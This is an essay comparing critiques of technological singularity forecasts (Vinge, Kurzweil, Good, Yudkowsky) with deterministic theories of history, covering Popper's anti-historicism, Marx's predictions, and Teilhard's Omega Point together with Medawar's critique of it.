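# Critiques of technological singularity forecasts and their parallels with deterministic theories of history

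## What singularity forecasts claim and what historical determinism is

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs no longer continue as before. Writers have made such forecasts since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly because technology seems to improve faster and faster and because machines may one day improve it themselves. Critics reply that these forecasts resemble older theories of history. Karl Marx, on the usual reading, held that history moves by laws towards a known end. The American historian Henry Adams tried to fit history's acceleration to a curve, and the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected human thought to converge on a final unity. The critics argue that if those theories went wrong, singularity forecasts deserve the same distrust.

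Whether that follows depends on what each side is claiming, and the key terms on both sides are ambiguous. "Singularity" covers several forecasts that disagree with one another, and "determinism" has a different meaning in the theory of history than in physics.

### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend of twenty-five years, a founder of game theory and modern computing. Ulam described a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people had known it could not go on.

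That one sentence is the only evidence. It is Ulam's summary, and he does not say which of the two men used the word "singularity". He writes only that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching such a point. Later writers have overstated this evidence. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), for example, says that von Neumann forecast the singularity's arrival. Ulam does write that, in politics, von Neumann's vast knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematician's term for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to happen almost at once, but it did not.

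Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present use. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's earliest citation for it is a short piece he wrote for *Omni* in January 1983, though he later recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He wrote in *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In physics, the singularity is the point at the centre of a black hole, where "our ability to predict the future would break down", as the Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking. The event horizon is the boundary around it, and no light from inside that boundary reaches an observer outside. Vinge's metaphor borrows from both ideas, but mainly from the horizon,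 because people living before the transition cannot see what comes after it.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) openly changed von Neumann's idea. Vinge remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would merely acquire more technical riches than they could absorb. The word has since been used in both senses, with and without superhuman intelligence.

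### Three claims under one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted singularity forecasts into three schools and separated a modest core claim from a strong one in each.

*Accelerating change* is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so anyone who judges the next few decades by the last few will expect too little. Its strong claim is that this change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which people can use to predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. The standard example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip.

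An *intelligence explosion*, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, is a feedback loop in which machines that are good at designing machines build better ones, faster each time. The core claim is only that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average stays at 0.9, a first improvement leads to about ten in all and the process dies out, whereas if it stays at 1.1, growth continues until something else stops it.

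The *event horizon* is Vinge's own version of the singularity. Its core claim is that minds greater than human ones would make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because one would have to be as clever as a superior mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. The example also shows a weakness in the claim, since someone who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat them.

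Yudkowsky observes that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict a figure for 2099. A believer in the event horizon must object that nobody can predict anything that far ahead, and a believer in the intelligence explosion must object that progress will by then have far outpaced the old curve. Evidence for or against one school therefore does not always apply to the others. A smooth chart of chip performance supports accelerating change but does little to show whether a runaway loop is possible, and showing that the chart must flatten does not by itself refute Good.

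Eden finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account of the singularity, although he grants that the differences between accounts have raised doubts about whether the term is coherent. His own survey shows that the three do not always occur together, since the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to call the next step a discontinuity. Eden also distinguishes a singularity of artificial minds, which people usually fear, from one of technologically enhanced humans, which they usually welcome. When the heads of some AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had arrived, nobody could check the statement without knowing which of these events they meant.

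Another forecast is that people and machines joined by networks will form one thinking system, a "global brain". Teilhard called the layer of human thought around the Earth the noosphere, and he believed it would end in a unity he called the Omega Point. The global brain forecast does not require a machine smarter than a person, but it overlaps with Vinge's essay, which lists large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users as one route to superhuman intelligence.

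### Three growth curves

Much of the dispute about accelerating change is over which growth curve it follows. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays fixed. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks the same at first but then levels off at a ceiling, as a bacterial population does when its food runs out. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows.

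In the table below, each quantity starts at 1 and *t* is the number of years. The exponential column doubles every ten years (2^(*t*/10)). The logistic column grows at almost the same rate at first but has a ceiling of 1,000 (1000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−*t*/10))). The hyperbolic column follows 100 / (100 − *t*).

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.25 |
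| 40 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 1.67 |
| 60 | 64 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 256 | 204 | 5 |
| 99 | 955 | 489 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 506 | infinite |
| 150 | 32,768 | 970 | −2 (meaningless) |

In year 40 the exponential and logistic columns differ by about 1.5 per cent, and few historical statistics are that accurate. The logistic figure for that year would have been 15.98 if the ceiling were 10,000. An observer in year 40, with ordinary measurement errors, cannot tell whether the ceiling is 1,000, 10,000 or nonexistent. The percentage gap between the two curves roughly equals current growth as a share of the ceiling, so a ceiling becomes detectable only once growth is fairly near it. A good exponential fit is therefore no evidence that growth will continue or that it will stop. Anyone who expects a ceiling needs a reason from outside the data, such as a physical limit or rising costs.

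In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next takes 25, and the one after that 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single century. Only this formula reaches infinity on a specific date. An exponential curve gives a finite value for every year, so a forecaster who uses one to date the singularity must get the date from something else, usually a threshold such as the year when a computer matches the brain. No real population or output becomes infinite, however, so the hyperbolic formula must stop describing the world before the date it gives.

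### Determinism in physics and determinism about history

In physics, determinism is a thesis about the whole world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* entry says, roughly, that the world is deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes what happens afterwards. This does not imply that history has a direction, or even that the future is predictable. A pinball may obey the laws of mechanics at every bounce, yet no player can predict where it will be after ten bounces, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

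Historical determinism is the view that the broad course of events, such as a series of stages or a final condition of society, must come about even if the details vary. The philosopher Karl Popper used the name *historicism* for the view that history follows laws that make its future predictable, and he treated Marx as a leading case. A person can hold historical determinism without physical determinism, or the reverse. A physicist may think that natural law settles every event and still deny that history has stages or a goal, while a believer in historical stages may leave individual acts to chance. Some theorists did model their knowledge of society on physics. *Philosophy and Ideology* (Jordan, 1963) points out that Marxist-Leninists claimed the kind of knowledge that lets a scientist predict a system's later states from its initial conditions, so the doctrine's predictive record is a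 crucial test of it.

Fatalism is a third doctrine, that some events will happen no matter what anyone does, because a god or some purpose in the universe guarantees them. Historical determinism can become fatalism but need not. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl will settle at the bottom because of gravity and the shape of the bowl, not destiny. Similarly, an inevitability claim, the claim that an outcome will come about whatever people choose, is worth taking seriously when its author can identify a mechanism that draws many different choices towards one result.

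*Technological determinism* applies the idea to inventions, holding that technology develops by its own logic and that society follows. A technological determinist might think that the smartphone was bound to appear once chips and batteries had become small enough, and that schools then had no choice but to reorganise themselves around it. Schools that collect phones at the gate are a small piece of evidence against the second claim. Vinge's claim that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will" is a pure example of technological determinism. His reason is competition. He argues that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

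The "if" in that sentence makes Vinge's forecast conditional on what engineering allows, though not on what people choose. He also describes a world in which hardware performance levels off and no machine ever wakes up. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) places him among the "strong" believers in a technological transformation, who think it inevitable. It contrasts him with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks the transformation likely but says it requires present trends to continue and superintelligence to prove feasible. The "strong" label fits Vinge's view of human choice better than his view of engineering.

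### Laws, trends and prophecies

A *law* holds whenever its conditions hold, whereas a *trend* is a pattern observed so far, which ends if its conditions change. For example, a child may grow six centimetres a year between the ages of four and ten, but treating that trend as a law would predict a height of over three metres at forty. In a passage that the blog Farnam Street quotes, Popper grants that some trends have explanations, but adds that they persist only while particular starting conditions persist. He thought it was a mistake to treat a trend as though it had no conditions at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, one of his examples of a trend that tempts people into this mistake was technical progress.

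The distinction between law and trend leads to Popper's distinction between conditional prediction and prophecy. A *conditional prediction* is a claim that something will happen if certain conditions hold, such as that milk will turn sour if you leave it out of the refrigerator. Claiming simply that the milk will turn sour is a *prophecy*, because it has no conditions. Astronomers can forecast eclipses unconditionally because they know the relevant laws and know that the conditions will hold, since hardly anything outside the solar system disturbs it. Popper argued that society lacks this stability.

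Forecasters can state much the same expectation with or without conditions. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, divides the intelligence explosion into separate feedback loops for software, chip technology and chip production, and examines which of them would have to be strong enough for progress to accelerate. Readers can dispute each of these conditions, but if a forecast says only that the singularity is coming, they can dispute only the date.

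Some critics hold that singularity writers have slipped from conditional claims into prophecy. Perone, in a blog post that describes a comeback of historicism in this field, objects only to the scientific status that people claim for the predictions, not to the predictions themselves or their importance. His complaint is narrower than the objection that similar predictions have been made before. A tone of destiny shared with an older theory proves little, but if a forecast shares a step of reasoning with that theory, such as treating a trend as a law, it also shares any error in that step. Exposing the error removes a reason to believe the forecast but does not show that the forecast is false. When does a resemblance to a failed theory of history count against a forecast, and how much?

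## Marx's laws of history and Popper's argument against historical prediction

Critics most readily compare singularity forecasters to Marx. He claimed to know the laws of history and used them to make predictions, which can now be compared with events. Popper pointed out that many of these predictions had failed, and he also argued that logic rules out predicting the future course of history. If his argument is sound, it also counts against most singularity forecasts, however good their data. If only part of it is sound, critics who use it need to show that this part applies to the forecast in question.

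Marx was one of several European thinkers who saw a fixed pattern in history. G. W. F. Hegel, whose philosophy Marx studied and criticised, described history and culture as rising towards absolute knowledge. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, considers this view the clearest philosophical forerunner of the singularity. Auguste Comte, the founder of positivism, held that human thought passes through three stages, explaining events first by gods, then by abstract essences and finally by scientific laws. Oswald Spengler, who expected no final stage, treated civilisations in *The Decline of the West* as organisms that each grow, age and die. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, recounts that Popper counted all four as historicists, with Comte, Hegel and Marx among the optimists and Spengler among the pessimists.

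### How Marx thought one society replaces another

Marx's *productive forces* are the tools, machines, materials and skills with which people produce things. His *relations of production* are the forms of ownership and control under which people use them, such as serfdom or wage labour. In *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Marx argued that these relations at first help the productive forces to grow but later become their "fetters". For example, a guild rule that limits each master to a few apprentices may suit hand weaving, but it obstructs anyone who wants to fill a mill with power looms. Once the conflict is sharp enough, an era of social revolution begins. Law, politics and ideas rest on the economic base, so they eventually change with it.

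Marx named four epochs (Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois) and expected the bourgeois epoch to be the last in which the organisation of production sets people against each other. He added that a social order never disappears until it has developed all the productive forces it has room for.

Eight years later Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, described how capitalism would end. Large firms defeat small ones, so ownership gathers in fewer hands. Meanwhile, production comes to involve large numbers of people cooperating and deliberately applying science. The workers' misery grows, but factory production has also brought them together, disciplined them and taught them to organise. Eventually private ownership no longer fits this cooperative form of production, and the workers take over production. Marx expected this last step to be quicker and less violent than the rise of capitalism,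 because this time the many would dispossess the few. He wrote that capitalism produces its own negation "with the inexorability of a law of Nature". In a footnote he repeated the *Communist Manifesto*'s claim that the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the workers were "equally inevitable".

Marx's claim of inevitability rests on competition. On his account, a factory owner who gives his profits to his workers loses ground to a rival who spends his on better machines, so the good intentions of individual owners change little. Vinge similarly argues that no country can forbid automation without falling behind its rivals. Both men infer what the whole system will do from the pressure on each competitor, and the inference holds only while the competitors cannot change the rules together. The rules did change for Marx's factory owners. Parliament limited working hours in British factories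 during his lifetime, which he discussed at length in *Capital*, and unions and welfare states later altered the terms on which employers competed. This does not show that countries could reach a similar agreement about automation, but Vinge's argument needs support for the assumption that they could not.

### What Marx predicted and what happened

In *Miseria del transhumanismo* ("The Poverty of Transhumanism"), Bengoetxea (2025) says that four predictions failed: falling wages for workers, a falling rate of profit, governments' inability to calm the business cycle, and socialist revolutions in the most advanced capitalist nations. The record is more mixed than he suggests.

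Marx's argument that the rate of profit tends to fall appears in the third volume of *Capital*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894 from Marx's manuscripts. Marx held that only labour creates new value. Let *c* be what a firm spends on machines and materials, *v* what it spends on wages, and *s* the surplus, the value that workers add beyond their wages. The rate of profit is then *s* / (*c* + *v*). If each is 100, the rate is 100/200, or 50 per cent. Competition pushes firms to mechanise, and if *c* rises to 400 while *v* and *s* stay the same, the rate drops to 100/500, or 20 per cent. But if the new machines also raise the surplus to 250, the rate returns to 50 per cent.

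Marx devoted a chapter to influences that work against the fall in the rate of profit. Economists who have tried to measure the rate disagree about its long-run course, partly because they value machinery in different ways, so it is too definite to say that his prediction failed. Marx's defenders still face a problem, because almost any profit figures are compatible with a tendency that other influences may cancel for any length of time.

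Marx wrote in manuscripts of 1844 that society must split into two hostile camps, property owners and workers without property. By the time of *Capital* he was also writing that misery and exploitation grow as the great capitalists become fewer. Yet real wages in Britain, Germany and the United States rose several-fold over the following century. Small proprietors did become less common, but a large class of managers, professionals and office workers grew between the two camps, and McDonough points out that some workers became capitalists.

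Defenders answer that Marx meant poverty relative to wealth. Blake, in his sympathetic *An American Looks at Karl Marx*, lists both relative and absolute impoverishment as features of the theory. Marx wrote in chapter 25 of *Capital* that as capital grows, the worker's lot gets worse whether pay is high or low, which suggests he did not simply expect pay to fall. The evidence for relative impoverishment is mixed, since income gaps in rich countries narrowed for much of the twentieth century but have widened in many of them since about 1980.

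The forecast about the business cycle is hard to judge. Governments did not prevent the slump of the 1930s or the crisis of 2008, but most rich countries kept unemployment after 2008 well below 1930s levels.

Marx's theory failed most clearly in predicting where revolution would happen. If a social order must use up its possibilities before it is replaced, revolution should come where capitalism is most advanced, which in Marx's day meant England. In the preface to *Capital*, he told German readers that less industrial countries could see their own future in more industrial ones. But the first lasting revolution in Marx's name came in 1917 in Russia, where most people were peasants, and another followed in 1949 in China, which was also largely agricultural. Industrial countries such as Czechoslovakia and East Germany acquired communist governments only under Soviet influence after the Second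 World War.

Several trends Marx described did occur. Firms grew larger, science entered production and the world market drew in nearly every country. But a century of these trends did not bring the end of capitalism he expected in the countries where they had gone furthest. Any forecaster can likewise identify trends correctly and still be wrong about where they lead.

Marx gave no dates, and his defenders read him as describing tendencies that other forces may slow or block. The chapter of *Capital* on capitalism's end is titled "Historical Tendency of Capitalist Accumulation", and in chapter 25 he wrote that many circumstances modify his general law. In an 1881 letter to the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich, he restricted the inevitability of his account to Western Europe, which left Russia free to take another road. But in the preface to *Capital*, he also described tendencies working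 "with iron necessity towards inevitable results". His text supports both readings, but neither saves the whole theory. Events have counted heavily against the tendencies if they are laws. If other forces can block them, Marx could identify what pushes a society towards socialism but could not predict that socialism will come.

According to Bengoetxea, Popper thought that a theory is scientific when its predictions can fail, so he did not consider Marx unscientific just because his predictions had failed, and he credited Marx with a serious attempt. He objected to followers who explained every failure away. McDonough's example is the suggestion that Lenin's genius allowed Russia to skip capitalism. This saves the prediction but gives up the idea that economic forces, not gifted individuals, drive history. Popper's main accusation against Marx himself, quoted in the Mises Institute's *Karl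 Popper on Marx*, was that Marx had misled many intelligent people into thinking that prophecy is the scientific way to approach social problems.

### The argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper first criticised historicism at length in articles of the mid-1940s. When they came out as a book, *The Poverty of Historicism*, in 1957, he conceded that they had shown historicism to be a poor method without refuting it. He used the preface to supply the refutation, which has five steps:

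1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. A theoretical science of history, comparable to theoretical physics, is therefore impossible.
5. Historicism aims at such a science, so it fails.

Few people dispute the first premise. Popper thought that even those who regard ideas as by-products of material life must accept it. But the premise is itself a general claim about what drives history, so he needed at least one generalisation of the kind he distrusted.

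Popper's argument depends mostly on the second premise. He reasons that anyone who could predict a future piece of knowledge would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of the internet. A person who had a clear idea in 1957 of what it would be and how it would work would have made the discovery then.

Popper admitted that this argument was not a proof and referred readers to a formal one he had published elsewhere. He meant the proof to show that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and he extended this conclusion to whole societies. McDonough instead traces the premise to Popper's belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, so that much of it would be unpredictable even if we knew all its laws. A determinist can reject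 that belief, but the example of the internet does not depend on it.

The weakness is that the contradiction arises only when someone claims to know the *content* of a future discovery, not when they forecast that people will discover something or how quickly. In 1957 mathematicians had computed a few thousand decimal places of π. Nobody knew the hundred-thousandth, but anyone who had seen the new electronic computers could reasonably expect somebody to find it within a few years, as happened in 1961.

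A discovery's effects may also be easier to foresee than its content. McDonough offers antibiotics as an example of knowledge whose influence on history nobody could have foreseen. But a doctor in 1920 could have predicted how a drug that killed bacteria without harming the patient would affect infected wounds, even if he could not have described penicillin.

Popper's argument still gives a good reason to trust long forecasts less, but it does not establish the logical impossibility he claimed. In McDonough's other example, Thomas Malthus predicted that population growth would soon lead to mass starvation, because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. New knowledge can reverse an outcome that looked certain, and a longer forecast leaves more time for someone to acquire it. In forecasts of machine intelligence, an unexpected discovery could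 bring the event forward, and an unexpected obstacle could delay or prevent it.

Popper wrote that his argument does not rule out every social prediction, and gave conditional predictions in economics as an example. He also accepted what he called *technological prediction*, meaning the kind of knowledge an engineer has, such as how to build a shelter that will withstand a typhoon. The term does not refer to forecasting which technologies will appear. The Mises Institute expresses the form of these predictions as "if you want A, do B", which people can test by doing B.

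Under this distinction, the claim that an AI system able to do its designers' work would speed up AI research is an ordinary hypothesis, and researchers can test parts of it. A forecast that gives only a date for the singularity is a prophecy.

### Trends, laws and a history that happens once

A forecast of how fast knowledge will grow usually extends a trend. It therefore avoids Popper's argument about future knowledge but is open to his charge that historicists treat trends as laws. The accuracy of statistical forecasts of technology trends can be checked against the record, but Popper's reasons for the charge have to be judged by logic. The philosopher Peter Urbach examined those reasons in his 1978 paper "Is Any of Popper's Arguments Against Historicism Valid?"

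One of Popper's reasons is that human history has happened only once, so scientists have no new cases on which to test a law about it. By Bengoetxea's account, Urbach pointed out that this assumes a historical law has the form "every *x* has property *P*", where the only *x* is the whole of history so far. But Marx's theory concerns societies, of which there are many, and critics can cite Russia against it only because Russia is a separate case. The singularity is closer to what Popper had in mind, since nobody has observed one, although the growth curves behind some forecasts describe many separate technologies that people can compare.

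Popper also argued that no single law governs a chain of three or more causally connected events. When the wind shakes a tree and an apple falls, gravity explains the fall, but explaining why the stalk broke requires other laws and facts about that particular stalk. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that one law governs history, but a forecaster can still combine several laws with known facts, as engineers do.

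Popper considered neither of these arguments conclusive. He did consider another one conclusive. In the form that Bengoetxea takes from Urbach, it is that prophecies are unscientific and that historicists necessarily make them, because they forget the conditions on which trends depend. The word "necessarily" is doubtful, since Popper himself granted that a trend may support a prediction if someone can explain it by laws. A forecaster who states what a trend depends on, and gives evidence that those conditions will last, has not made this mistake. Jordan adds that, in practice, one can never be certain of having listed all the conditions. This difficulty applies to singularity forecasts, but it applies equally to forecasts that nothing unusual will happen.

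Other critics doubted that Popper's target existed. In *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review of the book, Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher sympathetic to Marx, asked who had ever held the view that Popper was so efficiently destroying. Popper himself had admitted constructing arguments for historicism that, as far as he knew, no historicist had put forward. *Popper Falsifies Marx* (1984) compares this to a treatise on elephants that includes camels and field mice because they share some features with elephants. Popper wanted to build a position worth attacking, and strengthening an opponent's case is legitimate. But refuting the stronger version refutes Marx or Kurzweil only if a critic can show from their writings that they held it.

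Marcuse also thought that Popper's arguments were ultimately political, and *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995) agrees that Popper wanted to deprive revolutionaries of their intellectual backing. This motive explains why Popper cared about the subject, but it doesn't affect whether his premises are true.

McDonough accepts Popper's argument against Marx but denies that it works against Spengler. Popper's second premise concerns scientific knowledge, whereas Spengler based his forecast on an intuitive sense of destiny, which he distinguished from knowledge of cause and effect. Popper called him a fortune-teller, and a forecast based on intuition does give readers little to check. Singularity writers who support their forecasts with data and causal arguments cannot avoid Popper's argument in this way, because they claim the kind of knowledge he was discussing.

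### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Another reason Popper thought society differs from the solar system is that people react to forecasts about themselves, whereas an eclipse takes place whether or not anyone predicts it. He called a forecast's effect on the event it predicts the *Oedipus effect*, after the Greek king who killed his father and married his mother while trying to escape a prophecy that he would do so. People's reactions can also make a forecast fail. If everyone believed a prediction that share prices would rise for three days and then fall, investors would sell on the third day and prices would fall earlier than predicted.

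McDonough applies this argument to Marx. By publishing an account of capitalism's weaknesses, Marx showed capitalists how they could avoid revolution by improving conditions before the workers rose. It is hard to tell how much *Capital* contributed to later reforms, since reformers had other motives and sources. Marx's forecast also promoted revolution, because Lenin's party had read him and set out to carry through the revolution he expected.

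A forecast's effect on the outcome makes forecasting harder but not impossible. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote will be 40 per cent plus a fifth of the share a pollster announces. A pollster who announces 48 per cent will be wrong, because the result will be 49.6, but a forecast of 50 per cent will be right, because 40 plus a fifth of 50 is 50. Herbert Simon made this point about election polls in 1954. However, the pollster has to know how voters react, and nobody knows as much about how governments and companies will respond to a forecast over several decades.

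The effect of forecasts on the events they predict also caused trouble for Popper, who held that the natural and social sciences share one method. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never removed the inconsistencies this effect brought into his work.

A singularity forecast can make the event it predicts more or less likely. According to an article in the Marxist journal Insurgent Notes, the singularity already serves as a credible label for large technology investments, whether or not it is possible. Investors who believe the forecast and fund the research make it more likely to come true, while a government that believes it and is afraid may restrict the research. An accurate forecast would have to allow for both reactions, but a curve fitted to past data does so only if people keep reacting as they did before.

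### Popper's argument turned on the singularity

Several writers have applied Popper to singularity forecasts, usually Kurzweil's. The economist Graeme Snooks accuses Kurzweil of historicism, and Stephens says that Kurzweil turned Moore's law into a "totalizing historicism". Stephens, whose thesis is a work of literary criticism, also finds that the singularity has the same shape as classical Marxism, in which history ends in utopia, though the likeness is between their stories rather than their arguments.

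In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, Silcox finds the case harder to classify. Singularity writers treat the event both as a product of human ingenuity and as something permanently beyond human reason, so he places speculation about its likelihood on the border between technological prediction and prophecy. People can make conditional claims about how to build a capable machine, which is an engineering problem, but what the machine would discover is the kind of future knowledge Popper thought unpredictable. Vinge's event horizon resembles Popper's second premise in this respect, but Vinge confidently predicted the approach of the event whose consequences he declared unknowable. After discussing novels by Iain M. Banks and a story by Bruce Sterling, Silcox concludes that anyone who tries to imagine life among superior AIs needs to be more sceptical than Popper was about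 people's ability to understand history.

Perone considers why people make such forecasts. He quotes Popper's remark that it is flattering to belong to an inner circle with the power to predict history, and that prophets run little risk of exposure because they can always retreat to a less sweeping prediction. He adds that a forecaster who makes as many predictions as Kurzweil will easily have some successes. Vanity would not make a forecast false, but the other two points suggest checking a forecaster by comparing the original wording of predictions with later versions and by counting failures along with successes.

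Bengoetxea applies Popper most fully, treating transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology, as a theory that claims to predict. He notes that the philosopher Max More denies this and says transhumanists expect continued progress without predicting anything specific. Bengoetxea replies that a movement with only general hopes and values has no claim to knowledge. Against the version of transhumanism he associates with Kurzweil and Bostrom, he argues that Moore's law and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns are at best historical trends, not laws of nature, so the forecast of a singularity around 2045 is a prophecy.

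This objection works well against reading a date off a curve, but less well against Good, whom Bengoetxea names among those who predict from these supposed laws. Good relied on a feedback loop, not a growth curve, and he published his argument the same year Gordon Moore first published his observation about chips. Bengoetxea says he does not aim to settle whether Popper's arguments are correct, so his case has the same gaps as those arguments, including the assumption that people who extend trends must be prophets.

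He has other arguments that do not depend on Popper. Some problems cannot be solved by any algorithm, and others would take impractically long even for small inputs. This is true, but people face the same limits, so it does not show that machines cannot surpass them. He also points to chaos in complex systems, which rules out detailed forecasts but not necessarily broad ones, such as where a marble in a bowl will stop. His strongest points are physical. Better hardware requires mining, materials science and enormous amounts of capital, and it is hard to think of any natural process on Earth that could grow exponentially for ever. Here he names conditions on which the trend depends, as Popper asked forecasters to do.

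### Marxists who reject the comparison

Some Marxists think the comparison insults Marx. The article in *Insurgent Notes* responds to two conservative magazines, *National Review* and *The Weekly Standard*, which had grouped Marxism with transhumanism as forms of "scientism". The article argues that Marxism is not technologically determinist, since technology does not develop in a direction of its own and its use under capitalism depends on what it costs compared with the labour it replaces. It argues that Kurzweil's view is determinist and distracts people from class conflict by promising technical solutions to social problems.

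This is a fair account of Marx's view on the use of machines, since he did argue that a capitalist buys a machine only when it costs less than the labour it saves. But Marx also wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists, and in his 1859 theory the growth of productive forces breaks the old order. Scholars have long disagreed about how much weight technology carries in his theory, so the difference between Marx and Kurzweil is smaller than the article suggests.

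The article also mentions an open letter in which singularity advocates asked the United Nations to take up their proposals. It treats the letter as a tacit admission that nothing about the technology is inevitable, since nobody needs to petition for something that will happen anyway. The same reasoning would apply to Marx, who spent years organising workers for a revolution he had called inevitable. In *Capital*, in a passage Popper quoted against him, Marx wrote that a society that has discovered the laws of its own movement cannot skip a stage but can "shorten and lessen its birth-pangs".

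## Teilhard's Omega Point and forecasts of a global mind

Like Marx, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected history to lead to a particular end, in his case a union of minds instead of a classless society. He began his account with atoms rather than class conflict. Teilhard (1881–1955) was a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who helped discover the "Peking Man" fossils in China. Jesuit leaders forbade him to publish his philosophical writings, so his best-known book reached French readers only after his death, when it became a bestseller. Later writers, many without his religious beliefs, have forecast a global brain of people and computers.

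### From atoms to the Omega Point

Teilhard de Chardin (1955) asked readers to treat *The Phenomenon of Man* "purely and simply as a scientific treatise". His argument starts from the observation that matter has grouped itself into increasingly complicated units. Particles formed atoms and atoms formed molecules, and later came cells, animals with brains, and human societies.

He then linked complexity to consciousness. People are conscious, and he held that nothing appears in evolution without some earlier trace of itself, so he concluded that even the simplest matter has a faint inner life. He called this the "within" of things, as opposed to the "without" that physicists study. Under his *law of complexity and consciousness*, he believed that a richer, better organised structure always goes with a more developed consciousness. To explain the rise in complexity, he divided energy into two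 kinds. *Tangential* energy links a thing to others of the same complexity and is roughly what physicists mean by energy, while *radial* energy draws it towards greater complexity.

In his 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere*, Teilhard de Chardin wrote that the branches of the evolutionary tree had always spread apart until human beings appeared. He thought human branches fold back together because people can reflect on their own thoughts, communicate and unite. The biologist Julian Huxley, a friend who introduced the English translation of Teilhard's book, illustrated the difference by comparing birds, which have split into about 8,500 species, with humans, who have spread across the world and remained one species.

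The result is the noosphere, the layer of thought around the Earth. Teilhard compared its parts to the organs of a body. He thought that schools and libraries pass on knowledge as genes pass on traits, and that a "brain" was forming out of researchers, radio, television and the new electronic computers. He welcomed mass unemployment as a sign that machines were freeing people to think, and he considered it a "biological absurdity" to put all the unemployed back to work on the machines.

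The last step is convergence. Because the Earth is round, people in a growing population with better communications keep coming into contact with one another, whereas on an endless plain their ideas could spread outwards and thin out. Teilhard thought the resulting pressure would bring people into ever closer agreement. He also thought the process must have a limit, because "Every cone has an apex." At that limit, the Omega Point, collective thought becomes centred on itself, as an individual mind is. He guessed that this might take several million years, after which consciousness would escape from time and space. According to *The Cosmo-Mystic*, he identified Omega with the Christ of Christian revelation.

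A cone has an apex by definition, but Teilhard needed evidence that human agreement converges like a cone. Agreement could instead level off, as an S-curve does, leaving people in constant contact but still divided. He came closest to a short-range forecast in 1947, when he suggested that the world's two great blocs would inevitably merge. The Soviet bloc has since collapsed, but the world still has nearly two hundred sovereign states. Because Teilhard's forecast of convergence could take millions of years to come true, this is weak evidence against it, and no event in a reader's lifetime could be strong evidence for it.

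Teilhard also wrote that people are moving towards unity "both freely and ineluctably". He argued that one free person may take a wrong turn, but free people acting together will always find the road. This claim of inevitability has a partial mechanism, since individual errors can cancel out in a large group, but they do so only if people err independently. Drivers who all freely choose the same short cut, for example, cause a traffic jam.

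### Medawar's objections

British reviewers welcomed the 1959 English translation. Towers noted in *Teilhard de Chardin* that several critics named it book of the year and one thought it possibly the book of the century. The biologist Peter Medawar, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1960, thought most of the book was nonsense. His review, *The Phenomenon of Man*, appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1961, and the blog post *P B Medawar in 1960* (2023) calls it "deservedly more famous than the book itself".

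Medawar's most serious charge was that Teilhard cheated with words. Teilhard used "energy", "tension" and "dimension", which have exact meanings in physics, as metaphors while still relying on their scientific authority. In different parts of the book, he describes consciousness as a form of energy, a dimension, and something that comes in particles. He also claimed that complexity increases "in geometrical progression" from single-celled animals upwards. A geometrical progression multiplies a number by the same factor at each step, as in 3, 6, 12 and 24, but Teilhard had no starting number for the complexity of a single-celled animal.

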